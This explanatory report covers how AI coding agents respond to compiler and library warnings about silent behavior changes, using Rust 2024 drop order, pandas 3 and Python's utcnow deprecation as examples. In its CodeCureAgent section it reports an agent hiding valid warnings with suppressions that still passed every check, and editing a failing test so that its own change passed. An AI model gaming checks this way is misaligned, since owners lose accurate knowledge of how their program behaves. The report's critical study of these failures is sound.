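# How AI coding agents treat compiler warnings that signal silent behavior changes

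## What is a compiler warning about a silent behavior change?

A compiler is a program that translates source code, the text that programmers write, into a form a computer can run. An interpreter does a similar job while the program is running. Both reject code that breaks the rules of the language and report an error. They print a warning if code is legal but looks suspicious, and the program still builds and runs. Libraries, the packages of ready-made code that most programs depend on, can also print warnings.

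Most compiler warnings are about the code as it is now. A smaller group warn of a silent behavior change, which means that after an upgrade to the language or a library, the same code will still run but do something different. No error appears when the change takes effect, so the warning may be the only notice anyone gets.

Programmers now give a lot of upgrade work to coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that reads a repository (the files that make up a software project), edits files and runs commands in a loop to finish a task. The program that gives the model tools and runs its commands is called the harness; Codex and Claude Code are two examples. During an upgrade, the agent receives the compiler's messages as text, mixed with other output, and has to work out how to respond to each one. It can make a preserving fix, editing the code so that the program behaves under the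 new version as it did under the old one. It can make an adopting fix, accepting the new behavior on purpose and adapting the rest of the program to it. It can also hide the message, or make an edit that looks like a repair but changes the behavior in a way nobody wanted.

### Lints, suppressions and warnings as errors

A lint is a named rule that raises a warning when code matches a suspicious or outdated pattern. Programmers use the name to switch the rule on or off. In Rust, the compiled language used in the main example below, every lint has a level. At "allow" the compiler prints no message, at "warn" it prints a warning, and at "deny" it reports an error and stops the build. Programmers can set the level for a single statement or a whole project.

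A suppression is a comment, annotation or setting that hides a warning without changing what the code does. Lowering a lint to "allow" is one example. Python programmers can suppress warnings with a comment at the end of a line or a filter that discards warnings of a given type.

Many teams instead make the compiler treat every warning as an error. In GCC, a widely used compiler for C and C++, the option is `-Werror`. This makes warnings hard to ignore, because the build fails until they are gone. However, suppressing a warning also lets the build pass, and is usually less work than fixing the code.

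### Four kinds of message

The consequences of ignoring a compiler warning vary a lot, but warnings look much alike on the screen, so it is easy to treat them all as routine chores.

| Kind of message | Typical case | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Style | A name or layout that departs from convention | The program works as before |
| Probable bug | A comparison that is always true | The bug, if there is one, stays |
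| Deprecation | A call to a function that the maintainers discourage and may remove | The call works until the removal, then fails |
| Semantics change | Code that a later version will read differently | The program keeps running and does something else |

A deprecation warns that a feature still works but is discouraged and may be removed. People are slow to respond to these warnings. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 97 studies, cites figures from the programming language Pharo, where other projects took a median of 20 days to react when a new method replaced an old one outright, and 47 days when the old method remained valid. Moving to the suggested replacement can itself change what a program does, but an ignored deprecation at least leads to a visible failure once the feature is removed, which a semantics change may never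 do.

The Rust compiler's source code distinguishes code that a later version will reject from code that "changes meaning". Both are among the reasons a developer can attach to a warning about future changes, which are listed in *Enum FutureIncompatibilityReason*, a page of the compiler's documentation. For changes between editions of the language, though, the choice of reason only slightly alters the wording of the message, so a human or model reading the warning has just one short phrase to tell the two apart.

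### A worked example: the order in which Rust destroys values

Rust ships incompatible language changes in editions, which are named after years. Each package chooses its edition with one line in a settings file, so old code can stay on the 2021 edition while new code uses 2024. When a developer moves a package to the next edition, the `cargo fix --edition` command in Cargo, Rust's build tool, rewrites code that the move would affect. In its migration instructions, the Rust project classes a difficult upgrade as a bug and asks users to report it.

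One of the 2024 changes concerns cleanup. When a value goes out of use, Rust "drops" it by running its destructor, the cleanup code for its type. The *Destructors* chapter of Rust's language reference sets out the order in which Rust drops values. A local variable has a name and lasts until the end of the block that contains it. A temporary is an unnamed value that the program creates in the middle of an expression and uses only briefly. The short program below has one of each.

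```rust
struct Noisy(&'static str);

impl Noisy {
    fn len(&self) -> usize { self.0.len() }
}

impl Drop for Noisy {
    fn drop(&mut self) { println!("dropping {}", self.0); }
}

fn measure() -> usize {
    let _local = Noisy("local");
    Noisy("temporary").len()
}
```

The last line of `measure` is its tail expression, whose value the function returns. It creates a temporary `Noisy` value and gets the length of the text inside. The result is 9 under both editions. Under the 2021 edition, the program prints "dropping local" and then "dropping temporary", because Rust drops a temporary in a tail expression after the function's local variables. Under the 2024 edition, Rust drops the temporary first, so the two lines print in the opposite order.

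The new order is more natural. Under the old rule, the compiler rejected some sensible functions because a temporary might still refer to a local variable that was already gone. The old rule was also inconsistent. dingxiangfei2009 (2024) points out in *Stabilize shorter_tail_lifetime*, the proposal to make the change permanent, that putting `return` in front of the tail expression made the 2021 edition destroy the temporary before the local variables.

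Swapping two printed lines is harmless, but destructors can also do work where order matters, such as releasing a lock. A lock, which Rust programmers usually get from a type named `Mutex`, lets only one thread of a program at a time use a shared resource. In Rust, a thread holds the lock by holding a value called the guard, whose destructor releases the lock. Suppose the temporary is a guard that protects a log file, and the local variable's destructor writes a closing line to that file. Under the 2021 edition, the program writes the line and then releases the lock. Under the 2024 edition, it releases the lock first, so another thread may be writing to the file at the same time. Or suppose that each destructor sends a message to another program. That program now receives the messages in the opposite order, so the message that a connection has closed may arrive before the message that the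 transfer finished.

Rust's *Shorter temporary lifetimes in tail expressions* (2023), the design document for the change, describes a stranger case. A function takes a lock in its tail expression, and its local variable has a destructor that panics (Rust's term for aborting on an unrecoverable fault). The function panics under both editions. Under the old edition, it still holds the lock when it panics, so Rust marks the lock as "poisoned" to warn other threads that the data behind it may be half-written. Under the new edition, it has already released the lock, so Rust doesn't mark it.

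The design document describes this as very rare in real code, since it takes a destructor with side effects and a program that relies on their order. That was an expectation, and the document also lists the frequency among its unresolved questions. When Niko Matsakis of the language team called the vote on the change, the full results of a trial run across published Rust packages had not come in.

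The warning for all this comes from a lint with the name `tail_expr_drop_order`. Rust's compiler tests contain the complete message. Its headline is "relative drop order changing in Rust 2024". Below that the compiler prints the affected lines and marks three places in them: the local variable, which the program will drop later than before; the temporary, which it will drop earlier; and the closing brace where the temporary now disappears. Then come the phrase "this changes meaning in Rust 2024", a link to the official explanation, and usually pointers to the two destructors. The last note says that "most of the time, changing drop order is harmless" and advises the reader to inspect the destructors for side effects, with releasing locks and sending messages as the examples. (The tests set the lint to "deny", so the headline carries the label "error", while the line about the change in meaning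 still has the label "warning".)

This is a good compiler message, but it can't tell the reader whether the change in drop order matters, because the compiler doesn't know. According to Rust's *Static TAIL_EXPR_DROP_ORDER*, the lint's own documentation, the compiler exempts some common types such as `Vec` and `HashMap` when nothing inside them has a significant destructor, and otherwise counts any custom destructor as significant. It doesn't check whether the order matters, so some of its warnings are false positives, issued for code that doesn't have the problem described. Users may also dismiss a correct warning as a false positive, a concern dingxiangfei2009 raised about messages that fail to name a relevant destructor deep inside a type.

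Lints that prepare code for a new edition normally come with an automatic rewrite. In an example from Rust's guide for compiler developers, a variable's name becomes a reserved word, so the tool changes `async` to `r#async`, and the code compiles under both editions. The lint for this change has no automatic rewrite. *Tail expression temporary scope*, the chapter on the change in Rust's edition guide, states that no rewrite can shorten the temporary's life and preserve the program's meaning, so `cargo fix --edition` prints the warning and edits nothing. The edition guide recommends that programmers inspect each case by hand, and the lint's documentation says the most probable fix is to move the temporary into its own variable.

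The the warning's timing may be the worst part for coding agents. The lint is off by default. It also stays silent once the code is on the 2024 edition, as Rust's tests confirm, because its only purpose is to help with the move. The warning therefore appears only if somebody enables the lint before the switch. An agent that changes the edition line to 2024 and then builds the project can get a clean build, with no sign that anything has changed.

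### A related change that the tool can rewrite

The 2024 edition made a similar change to `if let`, a construct that tests whether a value has a certain shape and runs one of two branches. Here is a case with a lock that many threads may hold for reading but only one for writing:

```rust
if let Some(port) = *cache.read().unwrap() {
    connect(port);
} else {
    *cache.write().unwrap() = Some(find_port());
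}
```

The condition acquires the lock for reading. Under the 2021 edition, the program holds that read lock until after the `else` branch. Because the `else` branch tries to acquire the same lock for writing, the program waits forever. Under the 2024 edition, the program releases the read lock before it enters `else`, and the code works.

The lint for this change, `if_let_rescope`, can propose new code. Rust's *if let temporary scope* explains that `cargo fix --edition` turns the `if let` into a `match`, which keeps the temporary alive for the longer period under both editions. This is a strictly preserving fix, so it preserves the deadlock too. The guide discusses a similar case and says the result is probably not what the programmer wants. It recommends reviewing every rewrite afterwards and changing back those that turn out to be unnecessary, so somebody still has to decide which behavior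 the program should have, even when the tool never alters it.

In a Rust users' forum discussion, *Rust_2024_compatibility lint and the if let temporary scope*, a programmer complained that the lint kept flagging error handling where it made no difference when values were destroyed. Someone agreed in a reply that the warning was not much use there. The programmer had already set both `if_let_rescope` and `tail_expr_drop_order` to "allow" for the whole project, while admitting that this left the lints "quite useless". This setting hides any warnings that matter along with the false positives. Someone in the discussion also suggested checking the flagged places before suppressing the lints in the same way.

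### The same problem in Python libraries

pandas, the standard Python library for working with tables of data, made a change in version 3.0 that many more people are likely to run into. Take a table of orders:

```python
orders = pd.DataFrame({"price": [10, 20, 30], "qty": [1, 5, 9]})
orders["price"][orders["qty"] > 8] = 0
```

The second line selects the price column, then the rows with a quantity above 8, and sets those prices to zero. This two-step pattern is called chained assignment, and pandas' *Migration Guides* explain a statement of the same form. In older versions of pandas, the line changes the original table, so the prices become 10, 20 and 0. In pandas 3, anything taken out of a table behaves as a copy, so the zero goes into a copy that the program immediately discards, and the prices stay at 10, 20 and 30. The replacement selects and assigns in one step: `orders.loc[orders["qty"]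 > 8, "price"] = 0`.

pandas 3 does print something when it meets chained assignment, a `ChainedAssignmentError`. In spite of the name, pandas documents it as a warning, so the program carries on with the wrong prices. Older versions had a different message, `SettingWithCopyWarning`, for code whose effect was hard to predict. Programmers had a habit of adding extra `.copy()` calls to make it go away, and pandas' release announcement for 3.0 tells them that these are no longer needed.

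Chained assignment is easy to spot, but the same problem is harder to see when a program stores a column in a variable and changes it a few lines later. Older versions of pandas could also apply that change to the table, and pandas 3 never does. Version 2 had an optional mode that warned about every such operation. pandas' *Copy-on-Write (CoW)* said the mode would be "very noisy" and that users didn't need to deal with everything it reported. The mode has no effect in pandas 3.

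A function's default settings can also change silently. A call that leaves out an optional setting uses the installed version's default, so an upgrade can alter the result of a line that nobody has edited. Chen and colleagues cite a count of 93 such changes in three Python libraries: 77 in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, 11 in pandas and 5 in NumPy, the library for numerical arrays. In one scikit-learn case, a new default for a classifier's `gamma` setting raised the classifier's accuracy from 0.05 to 0.82. Anyone who had built something around the old output would have wanted to know about the change, even though it was an improvement.

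### Why a passing build and test suite can miss the change

Researchers who study upgrades use the term "breaking change" for a change to a library that makes existing code fail. Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A syntactic breaking change alters the interface, for instance by removing a function or changing the type of value it accepts. A behavioral breaking change keeps the interface but changes what the library does, so that dependent code no longer works correctly.

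Under Rust's 2024 edition, a few programs stop compiling because they still need a temporary value after the point where Rust now destroys it. An agent that causes such a failure gets an error within seconds showing where to look. Other programs still compile but destroy values in a different order, and the agent gets no error to alert it to the change.

A study cited in the review sorted 1,519 breaking changes in npm, the package collection for JavaScript, by type and found that 1,034 of them, or 68%, were behavioral. The share may well be different in other ecosystems. Research has concentrated on syntactic breaks. Of the 21 papers in the review that deal with the nature of breaking changes, 18 examine syntactic ones and 9 examine behavioral ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to behavioral breaks being harder to measure, since a program can list the differences between two interfaces,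 while finding a difference in behavior takes manual inspection or a test that exposes it. By the convention for version numbers, only a new major version, such as the step from 2 to 3, may break existing code, but in the Java studies most behavioral breaks arrived in smaller releases.

A successful build shows that names exist and types fit together. It doesn't show that two destructors still run in the same order or that an assignment still has the same effect on a table, because neither is part of a type. Even a change to a type can alter behavior without breaking the build. One of the review's examples is a Java method that checks whether a whole number is even. If the library's maintainers widen its parameter from `int` to `float`, every existing call still compiles, but very large numbers are rounded in the conversion and the answer can be wrong. In a survey of developers, only 30%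 correctly predicted the effect of widening a parameter.

Tests can do better if they check the behavior that changed. A test that expects `measure` to return 9 passes under both Rust editions. To catch the change, it would have to capture the printed lines and compare their order. The obvious test for the function that panics while holding a lock checks only that it panics, so it also passes under both editions. A pandas test that only confirms that a script runs to the end will pass even if the prices in the table are wrong. Lock changes are even harder to test, because releasing a lock a few microseconds early does damage only if another thread acts at that moment. A test can pass a thousand times and the code can still fail in production.

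In the review's Java data, 162 of 296 behavioral incompatibilities changed a return value, 105 changed which exceptions the code raised, and 29 changed internal state or side effects. Rust's drop order would belong in the last group. About 36% of the 296 would have needed a nontrivial assertion to catch, meaning a test that examines an object's state or a complex result instead of comparing one simple value. That 36% caused 60 of the 112 bugs that the incompatibilities produced in real projects.

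## When should such a warning be fixed, and when suppressed?

The right response to a warning about a behavior change depends on what the program did before the upgrade and what its owner (the person or team responsible for it) wants it to do afterwards. A compiler can determine part of what the program did, but it has no information about what the owner wants, and a coding agent often has very little.

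### What makes a fix correct

Take a program *p*, a set of inputs, and an old and a new version of the language or library that *p* depends on. Write *old(p, x)* for the observable results of running *p* on the input *x* under the old version, and *new(p, x)* for the results under the new version. An edited program *p′* is a preserving fix if, for every input *x* in the set,

*new(p′, x) = old(p, x)*

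An adopting fix may give different results, but only where the owner wants them to be different.

Somebody has to decide which changes count as observable. The function `measure` from the Rust example returns 9 under both editions, so the upgrade matters only if a person or another program reads the lines that its destructors print. Most owners would exclude small differences in speed and memory use, since these vary between versions anyway.

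Threads make the comparison harder because the same input can lead to different results depending on the order in which the threads run, so *old* and *new* have to stand for sets of possible results. In the log-file example, one run under each edition may well look the same, but under the 2024 edition another thread can write its line before the closing line, which was impossible before.

The definition also covers code that an agent should leave alone. If *new(p, x)* already equals *old(p, x)* for every input, the unedited program counts as its own preserving fix, and the agent can suppress the warning.

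### Why a missing warning proves so little

Rust's drop-order lint, according to its source code in *lint_tail_expr_drop_order.rs*, checks each temporary with a significant destructor in a tail expression. It finds the point where the 2024 edition would destroy the temporary, then traces the program forward to where the 2021 edition destroys it. Along the way it collects every other value the program destroys, because the destruction order of these values relative to the temporary will change. The lint leaves out a few of them, such as the function's return value, and warns about the rest.

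The warning therefore depends on the code's structure, which many edits change. A fix that preserves the old order removes the warning, but so does switching the program to the new order immediately or deleting the local variable.

Changing the edition also removes the warning, since the lint only checks code written for older editions. An agent told to remove the warning could do so by completing the upgrade the warning is about.

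### Four responses to the drop-order warning

Here is `measure` again, as it stood before the upgrade:

```rust
fn measure() -> usize {
    let _local = Noisy("local");
    Noisy("temporary").len()
}
```

The easiest response is to put `#[allow(tail_expr_drop_order)]` above the function and change nothing else. The program behaves as before until the package moves to the 2024 edition, when it starts destroying the temporary before the function's local variables. This may be harmless, but an agent that suppresses the warning without checking the destructors is guessing.

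An agent can also read both destructors, as recommended in Rust's message, and then accept the new order. If one of the destructors only frees memory, the order makes no difference, and leaving the code unedited is a preserving fix. If the order matters and the owner prefers the new one, keeping the code is an adopting fix. In both cases the code can end up the same as after a blind suppression, so the agent has to write down what it found. Otherwise a reviewer can't tell from the edit whether anyone inspected the destructors.

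The fix in Rust's lint documentation moves the temporary into a local variable of its own. In the sample code, the new variable comes first:

```rust
fn measure() -> usize {
    let temporary = Noisy("temporary");
    let _local = Noisy("local");
    temporary.len()
}
```

According to Rust's language reference, a program destroys local variables in the reverse order of their declaration. The fixed code therefore destroys `_local` before `temporary` under both editions, as the original did under the 2021 edition. It also creates `temporary` before `_local`, while the original created it afterwards. Creating a `Noisy` value has no side effects, so the fix preserves the behavior of `measure`.

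The edit might not be safe when the temporary is a lock guard. Suppose the guard holds a log's lock, and creating the local value writes an opening line to the same log, which briefly takes the lock. The original program takes the lock to write the line, releases it, and then takes it again for the guard. The edited program already holds the lock when it tries to write the line, so it will usually hang.

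The sample in the lint documentation can also mislead. Before the fix, the local variable holds 0 and the temporary holds 1. The fixed version swaps them, so the function returns 0 instead of 1. Because the destructors print these numbers, the fixed sample prints exactly what the unfixed one prints under the 2024 edition. An agent that ran both to test the advice could reasonably conclude that the fix doesn't work.

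The creation order survives if the program declares the variable first and gives it a value later:

```rust
fn measure() -> usize {
    let temporary;
    let _local = Noisy("local");
    temporary = Noisy("temporary");
    temporary.len()
}
```

Assigning to a variable normally destroys its old value, but according to the reference, no destructor runs if the variable has no value yet. The program creates `_local`, then `temporary`, and destroys them in the order used by the 2021 edition. Even if creating `_local` fails halfway, the result is the same as before, because Rust doesn't run a destructor for `temporary` while it is empty. If a tail expression has several temporaries, the new declarations have to follow the order in which the program creates the values, because Rust destroys temporaries in the reverse of that order.

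This code looks odd, and it needs a comment. Without one, somebody may tidy it by merging the two lines about `temporary`, which puts the declaration after `_local`:

```rust
fn measure() -> usize {
    let _local = Noisy("local");
    let temporary = Noisy("temporary");
    temporary.len()
}
```

Now the program destroys `temporary` first under both editions. This is probably the most natural way to move a temporary into its own variable, and it removes the warning, but it introduces the new order before the upgrade. The 2021 compiler suggests a similar change for a related error, in which a temporary outlives a local variable that it refers to. It suggests saving the result in a new variable at the end of the block, so that the program destroys the temporary sooner. This is good advice for fixing the error, but it is wrong for anyone who wants to keep the old order.

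| Version of `measure` | Order of creation | Destroyed first, 2021 | Destroyed first, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, with or without a suppression | local, temporary | local | temporary |
| New variable declared and initialized first | temporary, local | local | local |
| New variable declared first, initialized later | local, temporary | local | local |
| New variable declared last | local, temporary | temporary | temporary |

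### Does the edition guide rule out a preserving fix?

The version of `measure` with late initialization keeps the temporary alive for as long as the 2021 edition did. This is consistent with Rust's edition guide, which states that there are "no semantics-preserving rewrites to shorten the lifetime" of these temporaries. The guide is referring to rewrites that give old code the new, shorter lifetimes. Those rewrites can't preserve semantics because they change the order of destruction.

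The design document, to which the guide refers readers for details, lists four options for the lint, ranging from no lint to one that suggests new code in every case, for example with "explicit `let` and `drop()` statements". The document calls it highly doubtful that anyone needs that last option, and adds that needing it might be a reason to abandon the change. This judgment is about how much existing code depends on the old order, and it leaves open whether a programmer can preserve that order by hand.

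Preserving it by hand gets harder when the tail expression belongs to a block inside a larger statement. Under the 2021 edition, a temporary can then outlive the block. In a bug report about the guide, kpreid, in *Edition guide for 2024 tail expressions incorrectly imply it only affects drop*, gives a short program that compiles under 2021 and fails under 2024, and notes that no new variable inside the block can repair it. A failed build is at least easy to notice. The same rule can also change behavior silently:

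```rust
let total = {
    let _local = Noisy("local");
    *counter.lock().unwrap()
} + next();
```

Under the 2021 edition, the program holds the lock on `counter` until the statement ends, including while `next` runs. Under the 2024 edition, it releases the lock at the end of the block. If the programmer declared a variable for the guard at the top of the block, the program would release the lock after dropping `_local`, as before, but still before calling `next`. To preserve the old behavior, the programmer has to declare the variable before the statement, assign the guard to it inside the block and call `drop` on it after the statement.

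The lint only compares destructors with other destructors, so its warning here would mention `_local` but not the call to `next`, even though leaving that call unprotected may be the more serious change. An agent that addresses only what the warning lists could therefore get this case wrong.

### When the code doesn't show which fix is wanted

Sometimes the code leaves little doubt about what its author intended. A pandas line that sets prices to zero is presumably meant to change the data, so the fix should make the assignment work as it did before.

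The right fix is less clear for the scikit-learn classifier with the new default for `gamma`. An agent can write the old value into the call or accept the new default and its better accuracy, but it can't tell from the call whether the author depended on the old value or trusted the library to choose a good one.

Rust's changes raise the same difficulty. A rewrite that preserves the old behavior of the `if let` example keeps the deadlock, which hardly anyone wants. For the function that panics while holding a lock, the design document suggests that leaving the lock unpoisoned "probably better matches expectations", but a team that relies on poisoning would disagree. dingxiangfei2009 says a program might need the old order if it uses locks or atomic variables as signals to protect something outside them, and calls this an improper use. That may be so, but the program's owner would presumably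 want it to keep working after the upgrade.

An agent can look for the answer in comments, tests, the project's history and the wording of its task. If these don't settle it, the agent should ask. If it can't ask, for example because it is running overnight, it should usually apply a fix that preserves the old behavior and mention this in its report. People who request an upgrade rarely want different behavior, and the owner can adopt the new behavior later. The exception is old behavior that is plainly a bug, like the deadlock.

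Asking about every warning wouldn't work, though. *build* (rami3l, 2025) describes the migration of rustup, Rust's installer, to the 2024 edition as semi-automatic because of "the sheer amount of false positives" in the compatibility lints, `if_let_rescope` in particular. If an agent sent its owner a separate question for each of these, the owner would soon stop reading them. The agent could instead read the destructors to settle the harmless cases, and ask only about those where the order in which they run has a visible effect.

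### The case for suppressing a warning

Suppressing a warning can be the only correct response when the warning is a false positive. In *CodeCureAgent*, Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) describe an agent that has to decide whether to fix or suppress warnings from SonarQube, a static analyzer, which checks source code against a list of rules without running it.

One of the warnings was about a Java class with a private field that nothing in the class used. SonarQube's documented fix is to remove such fields. But the class had an annotation from Lombok, a library that generates code during the build, and Lombok used the field to generate the class's constructor. Another part of the program passed a value for the field to that constructor, so removing the field would have broken the program. A later version of SonarQube treats this as a false positive.

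In another case, SonarQube warned that a method passed two version numbers to a second method in the wrong order. The first method was supposed to sort versions in the opposite order from the second, so it swapped the arguments. The agent checked where the program used both methods, concluded that the swap was intentional, and suppressed the warning with a comment explaining why. Swapping the arguments back would have reversed the sort order without causing a compiler error.

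Cases where following a warning's rule would break the code aren't very rare. Of the 1,000 warnings in the study, 62 came from rules that an older repair tool with fixed templates could handle, and six of those 62 were such cases.

A suppression should also hide as little as possible. SonarQube offers a comment that hides every warning on one line, and an annotation that hides warnings from one rule across a method or class. Joos and colleagues told their agent to prefer the comment, because an annotation on a class can also hide warnings about code added later.

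Suppressions of Rust's edition lints have this drawback only briefly. A reply in *Rust_2024_compatibility lint and the if let temporary scope* recommends switching off `if_let_rescope`, applying the automatic fixes from the other lints, changing the edition, checking that the code still compiles and works, and then deleting the lint settings. Deleting them also removes the last sign that there was a decision to make, so the reasons for that decision should go into a comment or the change description.

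### How well did an agent choose?

CodeCureAgent has two parts. The first classifies each warning as a real problem or a false positive. To decide, it reads the rule's documentation and the surrounding code, then checks whether the rule applies, whether the developer may have violated it on purpose, and whether a fix is possible without breaking anything. The second part edits the code if the problem is real and otherwise adds a suppression.

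Each change then has to pass three checks. The project must build, SonarQube must stop reporting the warning without reporting new ones, and the project's tests must pass. If a check fails, the agent receives the error messages and tries again. Joos and colleagues call a change "plausible" if it passes all three.

The researchers ran the agent on 1,000 warnings from 106 Java projects. It suppressed 304 of them as false positives, and 968 of its changes were plausible. One researcher then inspected 291 warnings by hand, one for each rule in the data. The standard was close to the definitions above, requiring the new code to mean the same as the old code unless an intentional difference fixed an underlying bug.

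| Inspected warnings | Agent saw a real problem | Agent saw a false positive | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 191 | 100 | 291 |
| Classified correctly | 186 | 81 | 267 (91.8%) |
| Also with a plausible fix | 178 | 81 | 259 (89.0%) |
| Also with a correct fix | 170 | 81 | 251 (86.3%) |

The drop from 89.0% to 86.3% comes from eight edits that passed every check but were wrong. It understates how often the checks missed a wrong edit, because Joos and colleagues counted a fix as plausible here only if the agent had also classified the warning correctly. This leaves out 19 suppressions that hid a valid warning. At least 18 of them passed the checks, since 303 of the study's 304 suppressions did. A suppression comment can't break the build or the tests, and it removes the warning by design.

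In five of the remaining failures, the agent mistook a false positive for a real problem, and in eight cases it classified the warning correctly but found no fix that passed. Joos and colleagues traced 11 of the 24 wrong classifications to the model contradicting information it already had. Another 11 came from missing information, mostly because the rule was poorly documented.

Running the tests made surprisingly little difference. Without them, the other checks would have let through only nine more changes that the full set rejected. Without both the tests and the second run of SonarQube, 123 would have got through. Of the three checks, only the tests ran the program, and the agent could edit them.

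In one case, the agent followed a rule's recommendation to replace `\n`, which always produces the same line ending, with `%n`, which produces the operating system's usual one. A test that simulated Windows then failed because it checked for `\n`, and the agent changed the test to accept either line ending.

The agent's change altered the line endings in the program's Windows output, a list of performance figures that other software may well read. Only the test had revealed the difference. Joos and colleagues present the change as a success, which it may have been, and say the agent also corrected a faulty test. By the definitions above, this is an adopting fix if the owner wants the new line endings, and otherwise a mistake.

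The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, so its error rates are poor evidence of how current agents perform. The weakness in the checks doesn't depend on the model. Most of the warnings also differ from the kind this report covers, since 87.7% of the sample were about code quality and none came from a change of edition or library version.

Wrongly suppressing a warning is riskier when the warning signals a future behavior change. Joos and colleagues regard their agent's mistakes as fairly safe because hiding a warning doesn't alter what the program does. This is true for code-quality warnings, but if an agent wrongly suppresses the drop-order warning, the program will behave differently as soon as somebody changes the edition.

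## Do agents replace deprecated calls without changing what the program does?

If an agent ignores a deprecation warning, the program usually fails visibly once the maintainers remove the old call. Following the warning can be riskier, because the recommended replacement may behave differently and silently change what the program does.

Whether a deprecated call and its replacement behave differently depends partly on why the maintainers deprecated the old one. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, list readability, redundancy, poor coding practices and bugs among the common reasons. A function deprecated only for its confusing name can be replaced by the same code under a better name, but one whose behavior led people into mistakes needs a replacement that behaves differently.

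### The example of `utcnow()`

Python's `datetime.utcnow()` returns the current date and time in UTC, the international reference time, without a time zone attached. Many other functions treat such a value as local time, which led people into mistakes. Python's developers deprecated `utcnow()` in version 3.12. Manganiello (2024), in *Where's my time again?*, quotes the warning, which recommends `datetime.datetime.now(datetime.UTC)` but has no notice that the rest of the program may need to change.

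The new call returns the same time with UTC attached. The recommended spelling, `datetime.UTC`, doesn't exist before Python 3.11. Willison's *Fixes for datetime UTC warnings in Python* describes how this caused an easily noticed test failure on older versions, which he fixed by switching to the equivalent `timezone.utc`.

```python
from datetime import datetime, timezone

old = datetime.utcnow()
new = datetime.now(timezone.utc)
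```

Suppose both calls run at exactly noon UTC on June 1, 2026, on a computer set to UTC+2. The variable `stored` holds the same noon, loaded from a database that doesn't record time zones. These are the results under the rules in the Python documentation:

| Expression, with `t` as the current time | `t = old` | `t = new` |
|---|---|---|
| `t.isoformat()` | `2026-06-01T12:00:00` | `2026-06-01T12:00:00+00:00` |
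| `t == stored` | `True` | `False` |
| `t - stored` | zero | `TypeError` |
| `t.timestamp()` | 1780308000 | 1780315200 |

The longer text in the first row matters if another program reads it. Some programs add a "Z", which stands for UTC, to the old output. After the replacement, they would write times ending in `+00:00Z`, which isn't valid.

In the second row, Python returns `False` because a value with a time zone never equals one without. Before version 3.3, this comparison raised an error. A program might let a user save a record only if the time of its last edit in memory matches the one in the database, so that two people can't overwrite each other's work. With the new call, the value in memory has a time zone but the value from the database doesn't, so the check always fails and the program reports a conflict that doesn't exist.

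Subtracting the two values or checking which is earlier raises an error, so an agent that runs those lines will find out about the mismatch.

The last row contains timestamps, which count seconds since the start of 1970 in UTC. Python treats the old value as noon local time, which is 10:00 UTC on this computer, so its timestamp is 7,200 seconds too low. The replacement corrects this. On a computer set to UTC, the two timestamps are the same, so a test run there can't detect the change.

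### Which fix is right?

The preserving fix removes the time zone again:

```python
datetime.now(timezone.utc).replace(tzinfo=None)
```

Everything that uses this value works as it did before, including the code that produces the wrong timestamp.

In the forum discussion *Deprecating `utcnow` and `utcfromtimestamp`*, Python developers argued over whether code that replaces these calls should preserve the program's behavior. The developer who proposed the deprecation agreed that one suggested substitute was a "1:1 replacement" but advised against it in most cases, because the program would keep using values that other functions misread. He or she wanted people to review their code because most of them were "probably using it wrong".

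For timestamps, the new behavior is normally better, because calling `timestamp()` on the old value gave the wrong result on any computer not set to UTC. But if a program measures how long a job took by subtracting one of these old timestamps from another, both are wrong by the same amount and the result is correct. If an agent replaces the call at the end of the job but misses the one at the start, a computer two hours ahead of UTC will record every job as two hours longer than it was. No error appears, because both timestamps are plain numbers.

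Databases are the best reason to choose a fix that preserves the old behavior. One participant in the discussion regularly wrote UTC times to databases and spreadsheets whose date columns have no time zones, using Python libraries that reject values with a time zone. The deprecation's proposer thought such systems were badly designed but accepted that their users were right to pass values without a time zone. The proposer had also removed `utcnow()` from Python's own library code and found that every use there was correct, but suspected this was atypical.

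So an agent has to trace the value to the code that uses it, which may be in another file or program. Moderne's *Replace datetime.utcnow() with datetime.now(UTC)*, an automatic rewrite rule, changes the call without tracing the value, and its description warns that "stored or compared values may need migrating". An agent can do better by checking the type of the database column that stores the value and reading the code that loads it.

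The discussion also covers a case from pip, Python's package installer. One developer proposed a direct substitution, but the maintainers merged a different change that also replaced some code for reading dates. Users then ran into errors caused by the date-reading code rather than the new time zone. A participant concluded that developers should replace deprecated calls and change a program's logic in separate steps. This seems like good advice for agents too, because a one-line replacement is much easier to review than one mixed with improvements.

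### Replacements in other Python libraries

He and Xiao (2026), in *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries*, collected 830 deprecated classes, functions and methods from 33 libraries, along with the replacements that the maintainers named in their release notes. They could compare parameters in 731 cases, and in 489 of these (67%) the replacement had the same parameters as the deprecated call. Parameters differed most often for stand-alone functions, in 41% of cases.

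When a replacement call takes the same parameters as the deprecated one, it is easy to write, but a difference in behavior is hardest to notice because every old argument still fits. He and Xiao state that their comparison doesn't establish that the two calls do the same thing, which they call "semantic equivalence".

They also ran each old call in successive releases to see when it stopped working. In 69% of cases it still worked in the release that announced the deprecation. In the other 31% it did not, so ignoring the warning isn't always safe even in the short term.

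Maintainers sometimes keep an old function name working by turning the function into a wrapper, a short function that passes the call on to the replacement. Version 1.6.0 of SciPy, a library for scientific computing, contains an example found by He and Xiao. A wrapper helps an agent by showing how the maintainers translate the old call into the new one. However, adding the wrapper may already have changed the behavior, in which case the agent needs the release from before the wrapper was added for comparison.

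Human developers eventually moved only 22% of deprecated uses to the replacement, according to a finding by McDonnell and colleagues that Lin and colleagues cite. An agent told to clear all of a project's warnings will therefore make many edits that people would never have made. Those edits are helpful if they are right, but they also create many more chances to silently change what the program does.

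### Why models keep writing deprecated calls

Language models learn to program from code written over many years. Much of it uses outdated library versions, so the training data mixes old and new calls. `utcnow()` was widely used long before its deprecation, so the data includes many programs where it was acceptable. If maintainers deprecate a function after the training data ends, the model lacks that information unless someone provides it.

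In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024), Wang and colleagues found that 37.4% of the library calls that GPT-3.5 predicted were deprecated. Later papers often quote this figure, but it is out of date, since GPT-3.5 was the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. It was probably never a good estimate for ordinary code either, because they built the study around 145 pairs of old and new calls from eight Python libraries. They also found that the code surrounding the missing call influenced which call a model chose.

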